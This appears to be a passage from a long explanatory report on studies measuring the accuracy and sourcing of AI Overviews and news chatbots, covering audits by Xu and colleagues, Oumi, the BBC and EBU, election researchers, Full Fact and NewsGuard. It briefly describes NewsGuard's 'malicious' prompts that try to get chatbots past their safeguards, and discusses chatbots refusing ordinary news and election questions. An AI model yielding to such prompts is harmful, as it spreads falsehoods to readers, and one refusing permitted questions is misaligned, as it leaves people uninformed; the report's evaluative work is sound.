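People also checked Grok's work. In 100 summaries, Grok had extracted 1,379 claims, of which 24 were faulty, and had missed 273 facts. (In the football example, it missed that ESPN would broadcast the draft.) People then reviewed 100 of the labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. In both disagreements, Grok's label was too favorable to the AI Overview. This is a good result, but 20 labels of each kind is a small sample. If one kind of label were wrong 14% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of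 finding no errors in 20 checks.

Checks like these matter because errors in an automated audit can produce an alarming figure. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models were to works that could not be found. After a reader questioned the figure, a re-examination traced it to errors in the checking software, and the new version withdraws it.

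### Unsupported claims in AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches from Google's public list of trending US queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026, each in a fresh browser with no search history. About half of the searches were about sport. AI Overviews appeared on 13.7% of all searches. They appeared on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. The rate was 84% for questions that began with "how" and only 7.5% for political searches.

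The summaries that could be checked contained 98,020 claims, and 11.0% of these were unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages contradicted each other on 1.4%. A reader who sees only the summary can't detect these problems.

The result looks worse when counted by summary instead of by claim, because only 42% of the summaries had support for every claim. The average summary made about 13 claims. If unsupported claims were spread at random, only about 22% of summaries would have been free of them, so they must be concentrated in some summaries. In 2.7% of summaries, fewer than half of the claims had support.

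The 11.0% figure is probably too high. The researchers' software did not read social media and video pages, so Grok could not count a claim as supported if it came from a Facebook post or a YouTube video. About 60% of the omitted and contradicted claims were in summaries that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather claims were also wrongly counted as unsupported. Google took the current temperature from a live feed, and the cited page had changed by the time the software read it hours or days later. In the climate category, which was mostly weather, only 48% of claims counted as supported. The true rate of unsupported claims for these trending searches is probably between 5% and 11%.

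Support was highest for some of the subjects where mistakes do the most harm. Cited sources supported 94.8% of claims in summaries about health, though there were only 74 of these, and 93.7% in summaries about politics. For jobs and education, the figure was 76.9%, or 87.7% without searches for school closures, which have the same problem as weather searches.

### Whether AI Overviews cite worse sources than ordinary search

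An earlier study, *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), found that AI Overviews cite more low-credibility sites, and fewer high-credibility ones, than the ordinary results for the same search. Xu and colleagues found the opposite. They scored sites from 0 to 1 on a scale that combines several sets of ratings, on which Reuters gets 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. Pages cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, and ordinary first-page results averaged 0.65. The difference was statistically significant in 14 of 19 subject categories, and the AI Overviews scored higher in all 14.

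The two teams ran different Google queries at different times. Aral and colleagues ran about 11,400 fixed English-language queries in 2024 and 2025, eventually from 243 countries, and took most of them from older research collections. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covered only 18.7% of the AI citations and 20.8% of the ordinary results. The scale Xu and colleagues used covered 60.5% of the AI citations and 51.8% of the ordinary results. Aral and colleagues also counted sources graded either "medium" or "low" as low-credibility.

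The comparison also depends on which searches are used. For the trending searches, 41% of the ordinary results were pages on social and video platforms, against 14% of the AI citations. This gap makes the AI Overviews' sources look relatively better, and it might not hold for the encyclopaedic questions that Aral and colleagues used. The newer result is the better guide to American searches in 2026, because of its date and because its ratings cover far more of the citations, but it doesn't show that Aral and colleagues were wrong about the searches they ran.

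Aral and colleagues saw AI Overviews on 67% of their US queries in 2025, about five times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. Much of the gap arises because two-thirds of the queries in the Aral study were questions, compared with 8% of the trending searches in the Xu study. On questions alone the rates are much closer, at 74% in the seven countries that Aral and colleagues followed over both years and 65% in the Xu study.

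Citing better sources would not necessarily make claims better supported. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.045) between the quality of the pages an AI Overview cites and the share of its claims that those pages support. The links also may not include every page the model read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites work by Strauss and colleagues (2025), who distinguish the pages that chatbots with search appear to visit from the pages they cite. An "omitted" claim could therefore come from a real page that the answer doesn't cite.

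Some of the cited pages may have been written by a language model. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real queries to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-written text. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that the detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, so the figure is rough, but a page written by another chatbot is weak evidence that a claim is true.

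### The Oumi test for The New York Times

The best-known accuracy figure for AI Overviews comes from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi searched Google for all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two tests, Google moved AI Overviews from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. Among the correct answers, the share that their sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to the Miami Herald.

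*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives Oumi's own account of the method. GPT-5 compared each summary with the answer key, and HallOumi++, a model that Oumi built, compared the summary's claims with the cited text. Support proved hard to check, and the February results on it cover only 1,609 summaries. Of these, 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported, meaning that the sources backed every claim in the summary. An AI Overview could therefore give the right year with a good source and still not count as fully supported because it included an unsourced detail that nobody had asked for.

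The rise from 37% to 56% may come from a much smaller sample. Webb reports the same two percentages for a set of only 158 questions for which Oumi had usable summaries in both rounds. In that set, they are shares of all answers, including incorrect ones. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. An increase of that size is unlikely to be chance, even with 158 questions, but the exact figures deserve less confidence than their wide repetition suggests.

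Google rejected the test in a statement to Ortiz (2026, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*), objecting that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, that SimpleQA is full of errors and that its questions are unlike real searches. The last objection has some merit. OpenAI kept a question only if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 got it wrong, so the set is harder than everyday searches, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* (2026) also points out. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid", but he approved of testing the product through its ordinary interface.

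Webb responds to the concern about errors in the answer key by pointing out that each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and on SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned-up version, differ by at most about three points. Three points is a small difference for a model answering from memory, but it is a third of the 9% error rate that Oumi measured, so mistakes in the key could account for a noticeable part of that rate.

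News coverage of Oumi's result also cited a figure from Google, that Gemini 3 is wrong 28% of the time. This matches a result in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), where Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. The model was answering from memory, and the remaining 28% includes any questions it declined to answer. The figure therefore doesn't describe AI Overviews, which draw on search results and, according to Google, do better. Together, the two results suggest that search cuts errors on this kind of question to about a third.

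Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. HallOumi++ detects unsupported claims, and Webb's post advertises both the model and the platform customers can use to build similar ones. A high rate of unsupported claims is good publicity for such a tool. That doesn't make the result wrong. Oumi checked some of the grades by hand, but the only sample Webb describes contained 25 summaries. Outsiders could not use HallOumi++ when the results came out, whereas Xu and colleagues released their code and data.

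### Why one study found 11% and the other 33%

Oumi found that the cited sources did not support 33% of 4,876 claims, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found weeks later. Much of this gap comes from the different methods, and probably little of it from the difference in dates.

The biggest difference may be what each study counted as the source. Many links in AI Overviews lead to a highlighted passage on a page. Oumi compared claims with those passages only, and left out summaries with any other kind of link. Xu and colleagues used the full text of every cited page they could read. If a museum's page gives the opening date in its third paragraph and the link highlights only the first, Oumi would count the date as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues would count it as supported. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may use text outside the highlighted passages.

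The studies also differ in how much text they count as one claim. Oumi checked summaries sentence by sentence and counted about three claims in each, compared with about 13 in the other study. Its summaries may have been shorter, but each claim probably also contained more facts, and a single unsupported fact can make the whole claim fail. If each fact has an 11% chance of lacking support, a claim with three independent facts has a 30% chance of containing at least one unsupported fact, and a claim with four has a 37% chance.

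The difference in questions has the same effect. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure details that few good pages cover, while trending searches are about events that many news outlets are covering that day.

The studies' results are close when they count whole summaries. Xu and colleagues found that 42% had full support, and Oumi found that 39% were correct and had full support. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because a summary with 13 small claims has more chances to fail than one with three large ones. Readers who opened every link and read each page to the end would find a rate closer to the 11%, while those who looked only at the highlighted passage would find one closer to Oumi's 33%.

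### Estimates of wrong answers per day

Oumi's 9% error rate has given rise to some very large numbers. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, starts from Google's five trillion searches a year and assumes that half of them produce an AI Overview:

5 trillion × 0.50 × 0.09 = 225 billion a year, or about 616 million a day

The Miami Herald article puts the figure at tens of millions an hour. Nine per cent of all searches would be about 51 million an hour, but only if every search showed an AI Overview.

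The result depends heavily on the share of searches that produce a summary and on the error rate. The last column below uses an invented error rate of 2% to show what would happen if everyday searches were easier than SimpleQA.

| Share of searches with an AI Overview | Basis | Wrong per day at 9% | Wrong per day at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | Trending US searches, 2026 (Xu and colleagues) | 169 million | 38 million |
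| 50% | Chandler's assumption | 616 million | 137 million |
| 67% | US queries, mostly questions, 2025 (Aral and colleagues) | 826 million | 184 million |

All of these numbers are estimates. The 13.7% comes from a list of trending topics, half of them about sport, and counts each query once however many people typed it. The 67% comes from a collection of mostly questions, whereas many real searches are just the name of a website. Both are US figures, while the five trillion searches are worldwide. The 9% comes from trivia questions chosen because older models failed them. Nobody outside Google can draw a random sample of real searches to use instead, and David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology told Ortiz that Google has not published comprehensive accuracy data of its own.

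We can still safely conclude that AI Overviews give many millions of wrong answers a day, since even the lowest figure in the table is 38 million. These figures don't show how many of those answers mislead someone. The Decoder also notes that the test didn't compare AI Overviews with ordinary search, whose results contain errors too. Without that comparison, the daily total can't show whether AI Overviews leave people worse informed than they would otherwise be.

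### Whether chatbots can identify a source

Chatbots have had a more basic problem than weak support: linking to the wrong page or to one that doesn't exist. The standard reference is *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) in March 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight chatbots with search, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They graded the replies to all 1,600 queries by hand. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results, so the task was easy for a search engine.

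The chatbots gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. Some publishers had blocked the chatbots' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and in those cases it would have been reasonable to decline. Only Copilot declined more often than it answered.

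The 60% is the failure rate on one unusual task, tracing a quotation to its article, though people often cite it as the error rate of AI search in general. A chatbot that fails at this task may still answer a question about the same story correctly. The researchers noted that the task may not reflect typical use and that they ran each query only once. All the versions they tested are long out of date.

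Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, ran a related test at McGill University. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about the stories in 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026, with web search switched on. Of the responses, 52% linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. The naming rate ranged from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT. When the researchers asked for sources directly, it rose to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude, so the models can usually name an outlet but mostly don't unless asked. The 52% is not comparable with the Tow Center's results because it includes links to any Canadian news site, not just to the original article.

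Links are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares six models on news questions. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its responses and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links less often (84.7%) and was right more often (93.7%). Across all six models, the correlation between linking and accuracy was weak and not statistically significant, though six models are too few to rule out a moderate one. A reader has to open a source to find out whether it supports an answer. In a Pew Research Center study from July 2025, which Chandler cites, people who saw an AI Overview clicked a link inside it only 1% of the time.

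## Testing answers about news, elections and public services

News organisations have reason to test AI answers because a mistake can appear under their name. In December 2024, some iPhones displayed an AI-written summary of BBC News alerts with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of a US health insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple suspended its news summaries a month later. Meanwhile, the BBC was collecting answers from four chatbots for a test.

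### The BBC and EBU audits

The BBC published its first audit of AI assistants in February 2025. Its journalists graded 362 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant issue in 51% of them. The BBC then repeated the audit on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives the results.

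Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked the free versions of the four chatbots the same 30 questions, and some added questions about local stories. Without knowing which chatbot had written each answer, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 answers to the local ones. They checked each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. They graded each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

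On the shared questions, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The 45% includes problems other than inaccuracy. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations. Many answers had more than one kind of problem.

| Share of answers with a significant issue | All | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini |
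|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% |
| Factual accuracy, leaving out the separate check of quotations | 17% | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| Context | 14% | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% |

Gemini's 76% is about twice the rate of any other chatbot, and the table shows that the difference comes from sourcing. The audit counted any answer without a link to a specific page as having a significant sourcing issue, so even an entirely accurate answer could count towards the 76%. Gemini gave no such link in 42% of its answers. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, for example, Gemini answered and added that such a widely known fact didn't need a link.

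Gemini also made wrong or uncheckable claims about its sources in 54% of its answers, while no other chatbot did so in more than 4%. For example, it credited a statement to CBC News but linked to five pages from other organisations. The wording of the questions may be the cause. Each one began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and EBU suspects that Gemini named the broadcaster without using its reporting. Few ordinary users begin a question like that, so the 76% is probably higher than it would be in everyday use.

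Gemini did slightly better than the other three on factual accuracy. It did worse on quotations, with significant issues in 20% of its answers that contained quotations, compared with 4% for Copilot. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%.

### How strict the graders were

The graders called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Some errors clearly could. For example, Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when in fact the law neither bans nor expressly allows it. Other errors matter more to a newsroom than to most readers. ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared a British man who had spent 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began earlier, while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's grader called this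 error materially unfair to the police, but a reader who believed ChatGPT's version would still have a roughly correct picture of the case.

Problems with context can seriously distort an answer even when its numbers come from the source. The Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better, and ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The scientists whose work it was describing had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The answer therefore implied a share of 11% instead of 86%.

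Results also varied widely between broadcasters. The share of answers with any significant issue ran from 26% to 67%, and the share with significant accuracy issues from 8% to 40%. Germany's international broadcaster, DW, reported 53% and 29%. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers to the shared questions in a given language. If the true rate of any significant issue were 45% everywhere, chance alone would put most results between about 36% and 54%. The rest of the spread must come from the languages, the available sources or the graders' standards, and the study can't separate these.

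Project teams rechecked every issue that a grader had marked as significant. This would have removed false alarms more readily than it found errors the graders had missed. As with Oumi's test of AI Overviews, nobody compared the answers with ordinary search results or graded the broadcasters' own articles by the same criteria.

### How typical the questions were

The BBC and EBU took the shared questions from real searches by their audiences and did not try to trick the chatbots. So the questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", are much closer to what people ask than the trivia in SimpleQA. They still lean towards large international stories, because the organisers chose questions that as many broadcasters as possible had covered.

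The failure rate depended heavily on the question. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The trade war question is partly a matter of opinion, but 47% of answers to a factual question, how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake, also had a significant issue about two months after the event. Several chatbots repeated an early US Geological Survey estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that this was a forecast, and that the Survey had given that range a probability of only 35%.

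Many of the broadcasters usually block chatbots from reading their sites but lifted the blocks while they collected the answers, which made the test easier than normal use in this respect.

### What changed between the two rounds

Only the BBC took part in both audits, so EBU compares the BBC's 362 answers from December 2024 with its 237 from mid-2025. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to be chance. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, but a six-point drop could be chance with samples of this size. Gemini's share of answers with these accuracy issues fell most, from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT's and Perplexity's did not fall. The share of all answers that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%.

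The two rounds aren't quite comparable. The first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, so the real improvement may be larger than it looks. But the organisers had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, which meant fewer questions about fast-moving stories and probably made the test easier.

Over the same period the chatbots almost stopped declining to answer. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* tested three chatbots before the UK general election of July 2024 and found that Gemini often declined questions about it. Gemini also accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in the BBC's first round. In the second audit, the four chatbots together declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. A refusal can leave people uninformed, as when Copilot would not discuss one of Norway's biggest news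 stories, about a doctor accused of abusing patients. But 17 refusals is very few when one answer in five had a serious inaccuracy.

### Same-day news in 2026

The second audit tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer ones have since replaced. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a study by researchers mostly at Stanford University, is more recent. On each of 14 days in February 2026, a language model wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC stories in six languages, and the researchers put them to six models with web search. Of the 2,100 questions, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%. Top scores in similar tests in earlier years ranged from 60% to just over 80%. Switching off search cut accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

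Because people don't give a chatbot five options to choose from, the researchers repeated the test without them on a single day in April. Average accuracy dropped from 87% to about 71%, and the best models lost 11 to 13 percentage points. The 29% error rate isn't directly comparable with the 20% in the broadcasters' audit, because these questions were much more exacting. Each asked for a detail from one particular article, and an answer could count as wrong because it came from a different source. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language shipping sites put it at 10 to 12%, so a reader given the higher figure has not obviously been misled.

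*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* reports that 33% of the errors in its main test occurred because the model found a relevant page with different details, and 39% because it found nothing useful. Only about 3% occurred because it misread the right page. So for news, better search would probably help more than a better model. It would help most in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. When answering in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

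When the researchers changed a small detail of a real story in their question, as a user who misremembered it might, accuracy fell much further, to between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

### Forum AI's 90%

In May 2026 the start-up Forum AI announced that chatbots had failed on 90% of questions about the US midterm elections. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes the test, in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok gave 12,542 responses to 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health, education and consumer matters. AI judges graded the responses for factual accuracy, political neutrality and source quality, and a response failed if it fell short on any of these.

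A much smaller share of the election answers, about 36%, contained at least one factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. So 54% of the answers failed even though the judges found no factual error in them.

When Forum AI asked what form of government the United States has, Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, though its description of the US system may still have been correct. Other answers failed on neutrality. Forum AI gave the chatbots two opposite statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it, and ChatGPT agreed with both.

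These failures do not seem to add up to 90%. Across all subjects, almost a quarter of responses failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Adding the 36% that contained factual errors gives only about 75%, even if no answer failed more than one test. Either the election answers were much worse than average on neutrality and sources, or the test of sources covers more than state-controlled outlets.

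The distinction is easily lost. The headline claim of Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article by one of Forum AI's experts, is that the tools "are wrong 90% of the time", but the body of the article gives the correct definition.

Across all subjects, about 30% of responses contained a factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Many errors were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars, but others were large. Gemini reported that premiums for one kind of health insurance in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67% in 2026, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Claude attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to Raúl Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier.

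Forum AI's judges agreed with its experts 86% of the time, so they could have made many mistakes. But they flagged only 9% of ChatGPT's answers, so they can't have wrongly flagged much more than 9% of its accurate ones. If they judged all four chatbots the same way, most of the errors they found in Claude's and Grok's answers were probably real.

The ranking is less dependable. ChatGPT did best here and Grok worst, whereas in the February test Grok 4 beat GPT-5 by ten points. The models had changed in the meantime, and the February test used multiple-choice questions, which each check a single detail, while Forum AI counted an error anywhere in the response. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it would welcome a chance to review the data, and the other three companies did not comment.

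Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that Forum AI found errors in 44% of answers about breaking news, compared with 26% of answers on topics that change little.

### Answers that used to be right

Outdated information was one of the most common problems in the EBU audit, as in the answers to a question about the Pope. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in early May. In the last days of May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope. Gemini gave no link. ChatGPT, asked by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, linked to an unrelated Wikipedia article about Yle. Copilot linked to the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis and gave the date of his death directly below the sentence that called him the current pope.

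Copilot's search had evidently found an up-to-date page, and the model probably combined the date of death from that page with training data from when Francis was still pope. A reader can catch that mistake because the two sentences conflict, but the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini contained no such clue.

Sometimes the source is old. In 2025 Copilot told the BBC that a vaccine trial for bird flu was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. When asked who had won Portugal's parliamentary elections, it gave the 2024 result, although the country had voted again a month before the question.

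The Stanford researchers attributed only about 2% of the errors to confusion over dates or outdated information. But their questions included the day's date, which people rarely mention when they ask a chatbot a question.

### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Wrong answers about voting can do more harm than wrong answers about who is Pope, because a voter who believes an old registration deadline may lose the chance to vote. Voting rules are also hard to get right. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that US rules differ from state to state and often from county to county, and can change between elections. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, also warns that hostile groups can exploit data voids, which are topics with little reliable information online.

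The US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. The questions were popular searches suggested by Google's autocomplete, in their exact wording, about 63 close races. By late October the researchers had collected more than 150,000 answers. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) gives error rates from a sample of October's answers:

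| What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Voting logistics: a stated fact was wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Voting logistics: the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% |
| All questions: at least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| All questions: a clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |

More than half of the flawed answers about voting therefore contained errors that the researchers did not expect to make anyone lose their vote, but about one answer in 17 contained an error that might.

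Error rates depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If the sample contained equal numbers of answers from all seven products, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a congressional district in Michigan that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could miss the chance to register.

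Beginning in September, the researchers also asked four of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. For voting questions, 32% of the attempts in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

McQue (2026) reported on the test for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and asked the companies to respond to the findings. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, gives their replies. Anthropic objected that part of the research had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's answers through the interface and on the web and found them similar. Microsoft said that it had improved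 Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI complained about a different test, in which NPR pressed five chatbots to say whom to vote for and four gave lists of candidates.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since companies do add election features to their apps. For instance, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* says ChatGPT will display registration and polling-place information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, when Americans ask about voting. A researcher who uses the developer interface might never see this. But the nonprofit's comparison, though an internal check, is direct evidence on this point, while Anthropic has only raised a possibility. The one-in-three rate is the best available estimate for Claude in October 2026, and it could be out of date by the next election.

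Other tests that year looked at whether answers were complete as well as correct. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. The States United Democracy Center, a US nonprofit, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Most tests wouldn't count leaving out the official website as an error, but it makes errors harder to catch because that website is the easiest place to check an answer.

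Few people seem to ask AI about elections. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and found that about 0.5% of conversations in its US consumer app were about elections or voting. It expected the share to rise as election day approached. In a popular product, even that share represents many people, and they may need the answer on a particular day.

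### Public services in the UK

Full Fact's daily test of 22 questions covered similar topics in Britain, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity's staff scored the answers for factuality, timeliness, consistency, openness about sources and uncertainty, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on political questions. Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the sensitive subjects. *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, published by the trade site Disrupts, makes the results sound worse than they were. Full Fact's August 2026 analysis of false claims in circulation was less favourable than the daily test.

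The models repeatedly did poorly on questions about rules that had changed or that differ from place to place. Several gave a single answer for the whole UK when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules.

Voter ID is an example of how that can mislead someone. Voters everywhere in the UK have to show identification at a polling station in a general election. In council elections, voters in England have to show it too, but voters in Scotland and Wales do not. Suppose a woman in Cardiff without a passport or driving licence asks a chatbot, just before a council election, whether she needs ID to vote. Most of the pages a search returns are likely to be about England or about general elections, and the chatbot answers that she does. Official, current sources support the answer, but it is wrong for her, and she may stay at home because of it. To answer correctly, the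 chatbot has to ask where she lives and which election she means, or set out the rule for each case.

Twenty-two questions can reveal a pattern like this, but they are too few to show how common it is across public services. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, has a much larger set called CitizenQuery-UK. It contains more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers about subjects such as benefits, taxes, immigration and employment, generated automatically from gov.uk, the UK government's website. The researchers used it to test how accurate and how long 11 models' answers were, and how often the models declined to answer.

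Small models and freely available ones were competitive with large commercial ones. The researchers were more concerned about uneven answers. A model could do well on most questions and very badly on a few, and someone asking about their own benefits can't tell which kind of question theirs is. The models also rarely indicated when they lacked the information to answer. Their answers tended to be very long, which made the useful part hard to find, but requiring shorter answers sometimes led to more mistakes.

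CitizenQuery-UK has two limits as a test of everyday use. First, like most test questions, its questions are probably clearer than the ones people usually ask, and each has an answer on a government page. Second, gov.uk often covers only England on matters such as health and schools, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland publish their own guidance elsewhere. A model could therefore score well on the benchmark and still give the woman in Cardiff the wrong rule.

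## Testing answers about false claims in circulation

Unlike broadcasters and election researchers, fact-checkers test chatbots by starting with a claim that they know to be false and that is already spreading. They turn it into a question and see whether the chatbot repeats the claim. The claim may be a rumour a few days old or a long-lived falsehood, such as the denial of a historical atrocity.

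The failure rate from such a test applies only to questions about false claims. To use invented figures, if one question in 200 concerned a false claim and a chatbot repeated the claim 30% of the time, these failures would make up only 0.15% of all its answers. They may matter out of proportion to their number, because people who ask about a rumour have often just come across it and want to know whether it is true.

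### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited chatbots since July 2024. Each audit typically covers ten false claims and 10 or 11 chatbots. One claim in the August 2025 audit was that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fabricated news report with an AI-generated imitation of his voice.

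NewsGuard's analysts tested each chatbot on every claim with three kinds of prompt, as Desmarais explains in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* For the claim about Grosu, a neutral prompt asks whether he made the insult. A leading prompt assumes he did and might ask why. A malicious prompt tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards, for instance by asking for a news article about the insult. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

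NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts on the grounds that some users want a chatbot to confirm what they already believe and others want to produce propaganda. Those are good reasons to test such prompts. But people who ask a chatbot to write up a false story know what they are asking for, so the result can mislead only others. The headline rates average all three kinds of prompt. If chatbots failed on 70% of the malicious prompts, an average of 35% would mean they failed on only 17.5% of the other two kinds.

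NewsGuard's rate for each chatbot is based on only 30 answers, from three prompts on each of ten claims. It first named the chatbots in September 2025, when it published the results of its August audit. Inflection's Pi had repeated false claims in 57% of its answers, Perplexity in 47%, ChatGPT in 40%, Gemini in 17% and Claude in 10%. Claude failed three times and Gemini five, a difference too small to rank them, but Pi's 17 failures are too many to explain by chance.

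### Why the rate rose in August 2025

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, developers had given the chatbots web access and made them respond to more prompts. Chatbots that in 2024 had often refused to discuss a rumour, or replied that their training data ended too early, now searched the web and answered from what they found. For a fresh rumour, the results could be mainly the sites spreading it.

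The share of answers that debunked the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%, so the 31 points of non-answers became roughly 17 points of repeated falsehoods and 14 points of corrections. NewsGuard (2025) also gives a broader failure rate, which counts non-answers as well as repeated falsehoods, and this fell from 49% to 35%. The rate of repeated falsehoods alone is the better measure of whether people end up misinformed, because a refusal doesn't give anyone a false answer.

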